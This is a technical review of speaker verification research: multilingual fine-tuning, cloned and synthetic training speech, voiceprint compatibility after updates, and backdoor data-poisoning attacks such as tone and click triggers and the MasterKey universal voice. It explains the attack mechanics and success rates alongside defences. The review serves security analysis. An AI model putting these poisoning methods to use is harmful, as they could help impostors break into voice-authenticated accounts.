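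The cleaned data have two parts. Tidy-M contains 5.6 million clips in 81 languages from 212,617 speakers who each contributed in one language. Tidy-X contains 321,711 clips in 40 languages from 4,474 speakers who each contributed in two or more. The training portions include 141,623 speakers from Tidy-M and 3,666 from Tidy-X, and the remaining speakers are used for testing.

The researchers fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-34 and the much deeper ResNet-293, whose names give their number of layers. Both had already learned from YouTube clips of more than 117,000 speakers. The equal error rates before and after were:

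| Network and fine-tuning data | VoxCeleb1 | CANDOR | Tidy-M test | Tidy-X test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, none | 0.39% | 2.81% | 3.34% | 4.10% |
| ResNet-34, Tidy-M | 1.15% | 2.00% | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| ResNet-34, Tidy-X | 3.37% | 5.15% | 1.85% | 3.07% |
| ResNet-293, none | 0.30% | 2.97% | 2.74% | 3.89% |
| ResNet-293, Tidy-M | 0.53% | 1.60% | 0.35% | 1.65% |
| ResNet-293, Tidy-X | 4.00% | 5.53% | 2.50% | 3.72% |

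Fine-tuning on Tidy-M greatly improved results on new Tidy-M speakers. It also nearly halved the larger network's error rate on CANDOR, a set of unscripted English conversations between people who met online, even though Tidy-M contains only read speech. *TidyVoice* attributes this to the large number of speakers in Tidy-M. But many speakers alone are not enough for good results on other datasets. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch on Tidy-M had an error rate of 0.39% on Tidy-M but 11.14% on VoxCeleb1.

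Both networks became worse on VoxCeleb1. The paper calls the loss slight, but for ResNet-34 it meant about three times as many errors.

Fine-tuning on Tidy-X did far more damage, raising ResNet-293's error rate on VoxCeleb1 from 0.30% to 4.00%. Even on new Tidy-X speakers, the rate fell by only 0.17 percentage points, compared with 1.03 points for ResNet-34. The researchers suspect that the larger network overfitted, using its extra parameters to fit accidental details of the 3,666 people in the training data. They think it learned to cancel out differences between languages at the expense of telling speakers apart. They did not test this separately, but the much better results with Tidy-M's 141,623 speakers are consistent with it.

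For a bank, the results in the table are less good than they look, for two reasons. First, the similarity filter cleaned the test data as well as the training data, removing recordings that such a network would probably have rejected. Second, the equal error rates don't show a weakness of the larger network. On the Tidy-M test, ResNet-293 fine-tuned on Tidy-M had about half the equal error rate of ResNet-34, but it was twice as bad (0.19 against 0.09) on a measure that weights the false acceptance rate 99 times as heavily as the false rejection rate.

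### Language as a clue to identity

Forty-two teams took part in the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, which tested how well systems recognise people who switch languages. The organisers supplied a ResNet-34 variant fine-tuned on Tidy-X as a starting system. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system had an equal error rate of 3.07% on the 808 Tidy-X test speakers, who served as the challenge's development set.

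That average includes a rate of 0.88% when genuine pairs shared a language and impostor pairs did not, and 5.19% when genuine pairs differed in language and impostor pairs shared one. The system had evidently learned to treat a shared language as evidence of a shared identity. A bank using it would be more likely to reject a bilingual customer when switching languages and to accept an impostor who speaks the customer's language.

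The final evaluation used 2,200 speakers and 38 languages absent from the challenge's training data. The error rate was 9.06% when people enrolled in a familiar language and were tested in a new one, and 11.59% when both languages were new.

*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) tries to remove language information from speaker embeddings after training. For each multilingual speaker, the method subtracts the average embedding in one language from the average in another, which leaves mostly the effect of language. It then finds the 30 main directions of these differences and removes them from every embedding. This lowered the error rate from 2.70% to 2.18% on the development set and from 8.92% to 8.40% on the first evaluation list. The development result is probably slightly optimistic, because Hosseini-Kivanani used the same speakers to find the directions and to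 choose how many to remove. Most of the gap between familiar and new languages remained.

### Training on cloned speech

Few volunteers speak more than two or three languages, so Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to generate speech in more languages for *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*. For each of 3,495 reference recordings from the Tidy-X training speakers, they used Qwen3-TTS, which imitates a voice from a few seconds of speech, to generate ten sentences in each of ten languages. This produced 349,500 clips, each labelled with the name of the person whose voice it imitated.

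The team then fine-tuned a large network, already trained on several big speaker collections, with different mixtures of real and cloned speech. Adding clones to the real speech did not improve the equal error rate on the development set, which was 0.950% with real speech alone, 0.954% with a subset of the clones added, and 0.999% with all of them added. Cloned speech alone gave 1.022%.

Fine-tuning on cloned speech gave an error rate only 0.072 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on real speech, or about 8% in relative terms. That is a remarkably small gap given how few recordings the clones were made from. Li and colleagues describe these references as about a tenth of the real data, though 3,495 out of some 262,000 clips is closer to 1%. However, the network had already learned to tell speakers apart by training on real speech, and its error rate was 2.74% before any fine-tuning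 on TidyVoice data. The experiment shows that clones can adapt a good network, but it doesn't show that they could train one from scratch.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to a mismatch between synthetic and real speech. Extra clips in more languages may help despite the mismatch when real data are scarce, but with enough real data, the clones add little information about the speakers and bias training towards the sound of the synthesiser. In a plot of one speaker's embeddings, clones in the speaker's own language lie very close to the real recordings, while clones in other languages form separate clusters. This suggests that the clones kept the voice but also kept, or added, differences tied to language. The team did not isolate the cause, and it reports results for the clones only on the development set, where English and German, both supported by Qwen3-TTS, count heavily.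 The evaluation lists would have been a harder test because they contain unfamiliar languages.

Training on cloned voices creates a security risk that the error rates do not measure. When a clone is labelled as Anna, the network learns to place imitations of her voice near her real one, which helps a fraudster with a cloning program. A service that trains this way therefore depends more on its liveness detection.

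### Angry voices and growing children

Real recordings of angry or happy customers are scarce too. In *Improving Speaker Verification Robustness with Synthetic Emotional Utterances*, Koditala, Ju and colleagues (2024) at Amazon trained one network to make neutral speech sound angry and another to make it sound happy, while preserving the speaker's voice. They then trained verification models on 50 neutral clips from each of 192 speakers, with or without synthetic emotional clips.

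With 50 synthetic angry clips per speaker, the equal error rate fell by 21.61% for real angry speech but rose by 3.77% for neutral speech and by 5.12% for sad speech. All these changes are relative, because the team could not publish absolute rates under company rules. A relative rise of 3.77% would turn an error rate of 5% into 5.19%. This increase is small, but neutral speech made up 91% of the test recordings, and the error rate over all speech rose by 1.74%.

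The results for single emotions are less certain. Adding ten synthetic angry clips per speaker raised the error rate for real angry speech by 7.58%, while adding 20 lowered it by 2.69%. The test contained only 494 angry clips, so chance probably explains part of these changes. The trade-off reappeared when the team used all 413 training speakers. Adding 15 angry and 15 happy clips per speaker lowered the error rate for emotional speech by 3.64% and raised it for neutral speech by 1.18%, again in relative terms.

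Koditala and colleagues also checked whether synthetic training data had made the system easier to fool. They played it 3,000 clips from television and online videos, and it accepted fewer than 3% of them, which was within the limit they had set. Those clips contained other people's voices, so the test does not show how the system would respond to a clone of an enrolled user's voice.

Children pose a different problem because their voices change as they grow. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng et al., 2025) adds a small module to blur short-lived details of the sound, then enlarges the training data with artificial copies of the children's recordings. A program rebuilds each recording from its spectrum, on the assumption that the copy will preserve the child's identity but lose some details tied to age.

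The two changes together lowered the error rate when enrolment and test were a year or more apart:

| Gap between recordings | Original system | With both changes | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
| Two years | 36.6% | 31.7% | 13.0% |
| Three years | 34.7% | 32.6% | 6.1% |

Only eight children provided these recordings, and even the improved system made far too many errors for secure use.

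Within a single school year, adding the artificial copies raised the error rate in seven of 11 age groups, compared with the new module alone. In one group, it rose from 1.70% to 2.65%. The full system still performed better than the original in every age group. The copies improved recognition across years but reversed part of the earlier improvement within a single year.

### Why absent speakers are affected

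A speaker network processes every recording, whatever its language or mood, with the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers), so a change made for one recording also affects others.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the embedding of recording $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$. A small training step on a new recording $x'$ moves the embedding of $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f_\theta(x)\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,J(x')^{\top}g$$

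Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the embedding of $x'$, and the matrix $J(x)$ gives the effect of each weight on each number in the embedding of $x$. The two recordings share most of the network, so the embedding of $x$ moves along with that of $x'$. If they depended on entirely different weights, the product of the matrices would be zero and the embedding of $x$ would not move.

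Moving the embeddings can help, as it did on CANDOR. But the training loss is computed only from the fine-tuning data, so if the embeddings of two speakers outside those data drift together, the loss does not rise and training does nothing to separate them. When a model loses earlier abilities in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio*, argue that speech is especially prone to this because the same numbers encode the speaker, the words, the emotion and the recording conditions. They warn that a model may keep its benchmark score while the distinctions between speakers deteriorate. In their view, training only a small add-on limits the change but does not prevent it. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the TidyVoice results are consistent with it.

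A common remedy is to mix old data with the new. When Li and colleagues did this, their network had an error rate of 4.34% on the list in which all languages were new. A network fine-tuned on Tidy-X alone had an error rate of 5.02% on that list, although it did slightly better on the development set. The second network also had extra training to suppress language differences, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference.

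A model's forgetting during fine-tuning might even help a defender, since training on clean speech could erase a planted backdoor. Later experiments with hidden changes to speech tested this idea.

### Old voiceprints in a new network

An update can preserve a network's accuracy and still make every stored voiceprint useless. In the earlier example, Anna's voiceprint is (0.78, 0.54). If an update rotates all embeddings clockwise by 90 degrees, the angles between new embeddings are the same as before, so a test that computes both the voiceprint and the call's embedding with the new network shows no change. But Anna's call moves from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and now scores −0.57 against her old voiceprint, while Ben's moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and scores 0.82. With the threshold at 0.70, the system rejects Anna and accepts Ben as Anna until someone recomputes her voiceprint.

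Gao, Desplanques and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Embedding Alignment for Decoupling Enrollment and Runtime Speaker Recognition Models*, examined this mismatch at Amazon. When one network had produced the voiceprints and a separately trained network processed the new speech, the scores were not significantly better than random. The team trained a small network on speech from 200,000 people to translate between the two sets of embeddings. This let them keep the old voiceprints and still get between 60% and 100% of the new network's improvement. In the harder case, at a threshold that admitted 2% of impostors, a full update reduced false rejections by a relative 58.75%, compared with 35.48% for translation.

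Two networks can also learn from the start to produce compatible voiceprints. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lightweight Applications*, trained a large and a small network together to give the same recording similar embeddings. Using the large network for enrolment and the small one for verification gave an equal error rate of 2.31%, compared with 3.07% for the small network alone.

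These experiments do not show what happens after light fine-tuning. A fine-tuned network starts from the old one, so its embeddings may move only a little and old voiceprints may still work fairly well. An operator can check this with a criterion from image recognition, given in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020). A new model counts as compatible if comparing its embeddings with the old stored ones gives better accuracy than the old model alone.

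It is safer to recompute every voiceprint after an update. *Version Control of Speaker Recognition Systems* (Wang and Lopez Moreno, 2020) describes an approach by Google engineers in which a service keeps each user's enrolment audio and generates the new voiceprint from it. The service can do this for everyone during a shutdown, or for each user when they next make a request. It can also run the old and new networks side by side until all the voiceprints are ready. The saved audio then needs as much protection as the voiceprint, because anyone who alters it also alters every voiceprint later generated from it. Pindrop (2022), which sells voice authentication to call centres, reports the same incompatibility between old and new systems and has developed a converter for old voiceprints. A service that has neither the audio nor a converter must ask its customers to enrol again.

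### Small groups and open contributions

An operator who checks only the average error rate may approve an update that harms some customers. Suppose a network falsely rejects 3% of genuine calls. An update lowers the rate to 2% for most calls but raises it to 20% for calls in one minority language, which make up 2% of the total. The overall rate falls to 2.36%, so the update looks successful. The average can also hide a rise in false acceptances for one group, which makes it easier for impostors to enter that group's accounts.

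Error rates in the TidyVoice data can vary widely between languages. Before fine-tuning, both networks averaged about 3% error on Tidy-M, but *TidyVoice* reports 29.51% for Odia and 26.67% for Czech. Fine-tuning on Tidy-M lowered these to 0.87% and 1.57%. Some languages had very few test pairs, so individual figures are uncertain, but differences this large would matter to speakers of those languages. In the challenge's development set, English supplies about 23% of the clips, while Hausa, Yoruba and Upper Sorbian have fewer than 100 each. Hosseini-Kivanani notes that languages with more clips therefore dominate the score.

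Data for small languages is also easier to manipulate. Volunteers record and validate the speech in *Common Voice*, whose main purpose is speech recognition, which doesn't depend on who is speaking (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019). This openness made it possible to collect 81 languages, but it also lets in malicious contributors. The attacker described by Guo and colleagues publishes a whole dataset for fine-tuning, whereas a contributor to an open corpus needs only an account. In Tidy-M, ten malicious accounts would make up about 0.025% of the roughly 40,000 English training speakers, but about 1% of the 940 Turkish ones.

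None of these studies reports such an attack on Common Voice. The similarity filter offers some protection because it removes recordings that sound like a different person from the one in the account's other recordings. But it would probably miss a faint tone added to recordings of one real voice.

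## Tones and clicks as hidden triggers, 2020 and 2025

In verification, an attacker cannot tie a trigger to the victim's label, because the victim enrols only after training. Zhai and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2020. In 2025, Fortier and colleagues tested the underlying idea on a much larger dataset and had far less success against verification.

### One tone for every speaker

The most obvious attack adds the same tone to some recordings of every training speaker. If the network learns to associate the tone with everyone, it might also accept the tone in place of the voice of someone it has never encountered. Zhai and colleagues tried this for comparison by adapting BadNets, a backdoor attack first developed for classification. The tone unlocked almost no accounts on three of the four systems they tested. It unlocked nearly all of them on the fourth, but that system had also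 become very bad at telling ordinary speakers apart.

The GE2E loss, which they used for training, helps to explain the failures. Suppose a batch contains $N$ speakers, each with one recording of the tone. These recordings sound the same, so they have nearly the same embedding and the same score $S_k$ for any given speaker $k$. Their labels differ, however. Adding up the slopes of the loss over all $N$ of them gives

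$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial S_k}=N\,p_k-1$$

where $p_k$ is speaker $k$'s share of the sum in the loss, as before. The total is zero only when $p_k=1/N$ for every speaker, so training moves the tone towards a position that is equally similar to all of them.

How similar that is depends on how far apart the speakers are. If every pair among $n$ speakers has a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the direction in the middle has the following similarity to each of them:

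$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 567 speakers and $\rho=0$, this similarity is 0.04, so the tone matches nobody. With $\rho=0.5$ it is 0.71, which might be high enough to pass, but any two speakers then also have a similarity of 0.5, and the system confuses them far more often. The poisoned recordings can push a network toward a higher $\rho$ because they contribute to every speaker's centroid and give all the centroids something in common.

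In practice, training may not place a tone shared by all the speakers exactly in the middle of them. In a small experiment by Guo and colleagues, such a tone ended up close to just one speaker and had almost no effect on the rest.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, had a similar difficulty using a person's voice instead of a tone. They wanted the system to accept one attacker as anybody. When they only replaced some training recordings with the attacker's, the attacker could get into at most 36.1% of accounts on one dataset and 22.1% on another. Adding a term to the loss function raised these rates to 92.0% and 87.4%, but this requires control of the training process and not just the data.

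### A tone for each group of similar voices

Zhai and colleagues' solution was to use many tones. Their attacker runs the training recordings through a separate, clean network and averages each speaker's embeddings. The attacker then sorts the speakers into groups using k-means, a standard method that assigns each speaker to the nearest of several provisional centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

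The attacker gives each group a tone of a different frequency and inserts it into some of the group's recordings, leaving the speakers' labels unchanged. The labels still conflict, but now only within a group of people who already sound alike. For 28 speakers with a pairwise similarity of 0.5, the formula above gives 0.72, and speakers in different groups can stay far apart.

The network also has to learn to distinguish the tones. Guo and colleagues prepared 40 tones to test this design. A clean network placed them all in one cluster despite their different frequencies, but after training on poisoned data, the network placed each tone near a particular speaker.

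At login, the attacker claims to be the victim, Anna, and plays the tones one after another. If she enrolled after training and her voiceprint lies near the seventh group, the system may accept the seventh tone as her voice. The attacker needs no recording of Anna and does not have to know which group her voice resembles.

Zhai and colleagues call this the most restrictive setting for a backdoor attacker. The attacker does not control the training process or enrolment, or choose the network, but has full access to the training data and changes recordings from every group of speakers. A company that supplies the whole dataset could do that, unlike a volunteer who contributes to an open collection.

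They tested the scheme on TIMIT, which contains clean, studio-quality recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and on 500 VoxCeleb speakers with 20 recordings each. They trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They used 20 groups and poisoned 15% of the training data in each, and therefore 15% overall. The tones were 45 decibels quieter than the loudest speech. The two networks were an x-vector and a d-vector, which is an older design.

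In the results below, an attack counts as successful if at least one tone passes:

| Network and training data | TIMIT, equal error rate | TIMIT, attack success | VoxCeleb, equal error rate | VoxCeleb, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, clean | 4.3% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| d-vector, one shared tone | 7.7% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% |
| d-vector, 20 tones | 5.3% | 63.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
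| x-vector, clean | 3.1% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| x-vector, one shared tone | 4.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| x-vector, 20 tones | 4.0% | 47.3% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

The poisoning clearly worked, since the same tones opened few accounts or none on the clean networks. The exact rates are less certain. The TIMIT test had about 63 speakers, each enrolled five times with different recordings, but repeated enrolments of one person add little independent evidence. A rate of 63.5% therefore has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way, and chance may account for part of the difference between the two networks.

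Zhai and colleagues call the attack stealthy because they consider the attacked networks' error rates comparable to those of the clean networks. This is fair for the d-vector on VoxCeleb, where the rate rose from 12.0% to 13.0%. But the x-vector's rate on the same data rose from 11.3% to 15.7%. An operator with a clean network for comparison would probably notice 39% more errors.

### Twenty tries against a weak system

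The VoxCeleb networks performed poorly even before the poisoning, with equal error rates of 11 or 12%. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification*, trained an x-vector network on all of VoxCeleb2 and got a rate of 3.86% on the original VoxCeleb1 test list. Their best network, built on a large model pre-trained on unlabelled speech, reached 0.37%. The comparison is rough because the test lists differ, but a current service would use a far more accurate network than the ones poisoned here. Most of the difference probably comes from training on 450 speakers instead of the 5,994 in VoxCeleb2.

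Such a high error rate makes it hard to judge an attack that allows 20 tries. Suppose that 20 different strangers each try once to enter the same account, using their ordinary voices. If each has an independent chance $f$ of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1-(1-f)^{20}$$

If 20 strangers each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would be accepted is about 66% at the poisoned d-vector's error rate of 5.3% on TIMIT, slightly more than the tones achieved. At its error rate of 13.0% on VoxCeleb, the chance is about 94%, compared with 52.0% for the tones. Real attempts are not independent, because some voiceprints are easier to match than others, and the equal error rate only approximates the chance of a false acceptance. An impostor also usually has just one voice. Still, the 20 tones were probably no more effective at these thresholds than 20 strangers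 would have been. The tones might have a greater advantage at a strict threshold if some of them match a voiceprint very closely, but Zhai and colleagues report success at only one threshold.

In further tests on TIMIT, the attack success rate generally rose with the number of groups, while the equal error rate hardly changed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do better by using more groups, though each extra group adds another tone to try at login. Louder tones also worked better, and a higher poisoning rate raised both the attack success rate and the equal error rate.

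NIST's current guidelines on digital identity forbid voice comparison, but their limits on repeated attempts with other biometrics are a useful reference. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 50 it must disable the biometric check. These thresholds rise to ten and 100 if the system has an adequate check for replayed or artificial samples. An attacker could try all twenty tones under either set of limits, though the stricter set would add at least seven and a half minutes of waiting.

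A service that stopped accepting voice attempts after five failures would prevent many more break-ins. If exactly one tone worked for each vulnerable TIMIT account, five tries would open about 16% of accounts rather than 63.5%. The attempts would also be conspicuous, since the caller plays tones and never speaks. Guo and colleagues estimate that playing 40 six-second tones would take four minutes, which was one reason they sought a single trigger that would work on all accounts.

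The poisoned data may also be easy to find. Guo and colleagues tested a defence called activation clustering, which sorts training examples by the network's internal responses and looks for a group that stands apart. It found every poisoned sample from the clustering attack at each poisoning rate they tried, from 2% to 15%. This makes sense because a clean network puts the tones in their own cluster.

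Two later papers include success rates for the clustering attack in their comparison tables, but neither independently confirms them. Zhao and colleagues say they copied the numbers from Zhai and colleagues. Guo and colleagues say they reproduced the attack, but their results are identical to the original ones, and their table labels the original VoxCeleb figures as results for a different dataset, LibriSpeech.

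### Clicks and known speakers

Fortier and colleagues began with speaker identification. Their triggers were 220-millisecond clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice, about as loud as average speech and so audible to anyone listening. They chose clicks because these plausibly occur in ordinary recordings. Some earlier attacks had instead used ultrasound or transformed the speech with guitar-style effects.

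The researchers used the main part of VoxCeleb2, with all 5,994 speakers, and an ECAPA-TDNN network. For each target, they chose a group of 250 speakers, added the click at a random point in a fifth of the group's segments, and relabeled those segments with the target's name. They left the target's own recordings clean. The random position matters because training software cuts recordings into short pieces, and an attacker who only supplies data can't control where it cuts.

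With one target, they altered 1,062 of the 124,459 training segments, or 0.85%. When they added the click to other people's test recordings, the network identified the speaker as the target 97.49% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a clean network.

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, random wrong labels on 5% of VoxCeleb2 had hardly affected the error rate. Here, false labels on less than 1% of the data were enough to control the answer, because they all named one person and always came with the same click.

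Fortier and colleagues then attacked several targets at once, with a different click for each:

| Targets | Share of training segments poisoned | Average attack success | Range across targets | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 97.49% | – | 92.14% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 83.72% | 79.34–90.34% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 72.29% | 53.75–93.82% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 75.40% | 53.16–93.32% | 91.56% |
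| 50 | 16.63% | 65.98% | 50.33–93.20% | 91.05% |

Even with 50 targets, benign accuracy was only 1.12 percentage points below that of the clean network.

The fall in success has several possible causes. Fortier and colleagues reduced each group from 250 speakers to 100 so that 50 targets would fit in the dataset. Each click then appeared in about 410 training segments, compared with about 1,000 in the other tests, and this alone could have weakened the attack. The clicks also differ in how well they work, so the single-target result, which comes from one click and one target, may be unusually good. Fortier and colleagues suspect that a network with many triggers starts to treat the weaker ones as noise, but they did not test this.

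Louder test clicks worked moderately better. In another set of tests, the training clicks had between half and twice the energy of the speech. With one target, the attack succeeded 84.83% of the time when the test click had half the energy of the speech and 93.32% when it had twice the energy. With 50 targets, the averages were 59.81% and 69.06%. The 95.04% success rate in Fortier and colleagues' abstract, given for attacks on up to 50 speakers, is the best result for any one of the 50 targets. The average in the same test was 68.92%.

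They also repeated the 20-target attack with the same click for every target. The network identified the speaker as the intended target only 5.08% of the time and as one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time, almost exactly as the calculation for a shared tone predicts. The network had learned to associate the click with all 20 targets, and with nothing to distinguish them, it gave each about one chance in 20. With separate clicks, it chose the wrong target in 0.17% of cases, even though all the triggers were similar sounds of equal length and loudness.

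The two versions of the attack show that learning to recognise a click was not the main difficulty. The shared click produced one of the 20 names in 99.8% of cases, a higher rate than for the separate clicks, probably because the network had 20 times as many examples of it. Fortier and colleagues note that a shared trigger could therefore be useful against a system that admits any member of a group.

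All these tests added the clicks digitally to existing recordings. A click made in a room would vary with the microphone, distance and echo, so it might work less often.

### Victims who resemble a training speaker

For verification, Fortier and colleagues distinguish the target, the training speaker whose name is attached to the poisoned recordings, from the victim, the enrolled person the attacker wants to impersonate. The click makes a stranger's recording resemble the target. Whether it also matches the victim depends on how alike the target and victim sound.

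Suppose a recording with the click has a cosine similarity of $a$ to the target, and the victim's voiceprint has a similarity of $b$ to the target. If the recording and the voiceprint differ from the target in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is approximately

$$\cos(\text{recording},\text{voiceprint})\approx a\,b$$

With $a=0.9$, a victim whose similarity to the target is 0.6 gives a score of 0.54, and a victim whose similarity is 0.9 gives 0.81. At Anna's bank, where the threshold was 0.70, only the second attempt would pass. Even a perfect backdoor, with $a=1$, would fail against the first victim.

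The first verification experiment used the network from the 20-target attack. For each target, Fortier and colleagues chose the most similar person among 1,211 enrolled VoxCeleb1 speakers. The similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most attack success rates were below 20%. These rates are low but not negligible for a single attempt, since at the equal error rate of about 2.6%, the system would accept an ordinary impostor only about once in 40 tries.

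The second experiment gave the attacker much better conditions. Fortier and colleagues averaged each speaker's embeddings from a clean network and compared each of the 1,211 enrolled people with all 5,994 training speakers. They kept the 20 most similar pairs, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98, and trained a new network with the training speakers in those pairs as targets. The attack now succeeded more than 90% of the time for several victims with a similarity above 0.80, but it still failed for some others who were just as similar to their targets. Differences between the clicks may explain this, as in identification.

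Such pairs are rare. The lowest similarity among the 20 was 0.75, so fewer than 20 of the 1,211 enrolled speakers, or under 1.7%, had a match above 0.80. Most enrolled speakers had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70 to their closest training speaker, and attacks in that range succeeded much less often.

The pair's similarity of 0.98 is surprisingly high for two different people. Chung and colleagues say that the main part of VoxCeleb2 shares no speakers with VoxCeleb1, but labelling errors like those described earlier could have put the same person in both under different names. The victim would then have been in the training data. Fortier and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which would affect only the most extreme result.

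An attacker would also find it hard to identify these victims, because doing so requires recordings of the enrolled people, access to the training data and a clean network to compare the two. The attacker would then be limited to people who sounded like a training speaker, rather than being able to choose those with the most money. Someone who already has good recordings of a victim could clone the voice without poisoning anything.

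As in identification, ordinary tests would reveal little of the poisoning. The equal error rate on the original VoxCeleb1 list was 2.38% for the clean network, 2.61% for the first poisoned network and 2.55% for the second. All three are well above the 0.87% originally reported for ECAPA-TDNN, so this was not the most accurate version of the design. A bank's stricter threshold would block more of the attacks, particularly those on victims who only moderately resemble the target.

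### The clustering scheme on VoxCeleb2

Fortier and colleagues also report that the clustering scheme was unsuccessful on large datasets such as VoxCeleb2. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether the success rate fell or the attack failed completely. Their experiments with pairs of speakers make the failure plausible. They treat a victim and the closest training speaker as the smallest possible cluster. If a trigger for one speaker seldom works against someone with a similarity of 0.6, a tone for a whole group is unlikely to do better on any single attempt. The two tests are not exactly equivalent, because the clustering attacker can try every tone and the attacker with a click cannot.

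Group size may be part of the reason. Twenty groups of VoxCeleb2 speakers would contain about 300 people each, compared with about 28 in TIMIT, and a tone representing 300 voices may not be very close to any of them. An attacker could form smaller groups, but groups of 28 would require more than 200 tones and, in the worst case, as many login attempts.

The attack's success may also depend on the network. In a test by Guo and colleagues with an older network, the average similarity between a new speaker and the closest person in a public dataset rose from about 0.5 with 100 people to more than 0.7 with 900. By that trend, a dataset of 5,994 speakers should contain a close match for almost everyone, but in Fortier and colleagues' network, most new speakers had no match above 0.70. Similarity scores from different networks are not directly comparable, but a network that separates voices better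 should also leave fewer new speakers close enough to a training speaker for this kind of attack to work. If so, improving ordinary accuracy would offer some protection, even when the operator does not know that the data are poisoned.

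## MasterKey, 2023: one artificial voice for many accounts

Playing 20 tones down a telephone line is slow and conspicuous, and few customers closely resemble a training speaker. Guo and colleagues wanted a single recording, about three seconds long, that sounds like ordinary speech and matches almost any account. They assumed the attacker has no recordings of the victims and does not know the provider's network or its original training data. Their attack, MasterKey, starts with a fine-tuning dataset in which the same artificial voice appears under every speaker's name. After a provider trains on this dataset, the attacker calls, claims to be a customer and plays the recording.

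A tone shared by all the speakers had ended up close to only one of them, so MasterKey uses a voice that is in the middle of the speakers' voices before training begins.

### The voice in the middle

To find that voice, the attacker runs public recordings through a substitute network and averages each speaker's embeddings into a centroid. For $n$ centroids $c_j$ with average $\bar c$, the total squared distance from an embedding $e$ is

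$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|e-c_j\|^2=n\,\|e-\bar c\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|c_j-\bar c\|^2$$

The second sum does not depend on $e$, so the total is smallest when $e=\bar c$. Guo and colleagues use unsquared distances in their formula, which strictly gives a slightly different central point. But the average is also the right choice for cosine similarity, because if all the centroids have length one, no direction has a higher average similarity to them than that of $\bar c$. A speech generator then produces a sentence in a voice with roughly this embedding.

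How well the average voice matches each speaker depends on how similar the speakers are to one another. Suppose every pair has a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The sum of the $n$ vectors has a squared length of $n+n(n-1)\rho$, and its dot product with any one of them is $1+(n-1)\rho$. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the formula used earlier for a shared tone:

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

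| Similarity between any two speakers | Average of 2 voices | Average of 10 | Average of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

One artificial voice can match two people fairly easily, even if their voices are unrelated. *Voice Morphing* (2023) proposes a synthetic voice that blends two people. For example, an exam candidate could enrol the blend so that an accomplice can take the test. With more speakers, the similarity falls towards $\sqrt\rho$. Guo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, which an average of many voices can therefore reach only if $\rho$ is at least $0.75^2$, or about 0.56.

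The same limit applies to people who were not in the average. If a new customer also has a similarity of $\rho$ to every training speaker, the customer's similarity to the average voice is

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

which also approaches $\sqrt\rho$. For 500 speakers and $\rho=0.5$ it is 0.71, the same as for the training speakers. The attacker therefore does not need a training speaker who resembles the victim. An ordinary stranger's voiceprint would score only $\rho$, or 0.50, against the same customer.

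Real networks may keep voices too far apart for this. In *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, Stan (2023) compared six public networks on 46 people reading the same sentences. In one version of ECAPA-TDNN, the two most similar speakers had an average similarity of only 0.42. Even if every pair had been that close, the average voice would have scored about 0.66. Voiceprints averaged from several recordings are somewhat closer together than single recordings, but most pairs of speakers were further apart than these two.

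The overall average is also not always the best choice. Suppose half the speakers are women and half are men, with a similarity of 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The average of everyone scores 0.71 with each person, so it opens no accounts at a threshold of 0.75. The average of the women scores 0.84 with every woman and 0.36 with every man, so it opens half the accounts.

Poisoning is meant to close the remaining gap through fine-tuning, which pulls the artificial voice and all the speakers towards one another. This can make the speakers harder to tell apart, as a shared tone can.

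### Six networks and 310 strangers

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained networks on poisoned versions of TIMIT and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. For every 100 seconds of a speaker's audio, they added 15 seconds of the artificial voice under that speaker's name. They excluded a fifth of the speakers in each collection from training, 310 people in all, and enrolled them afterwards as victims.

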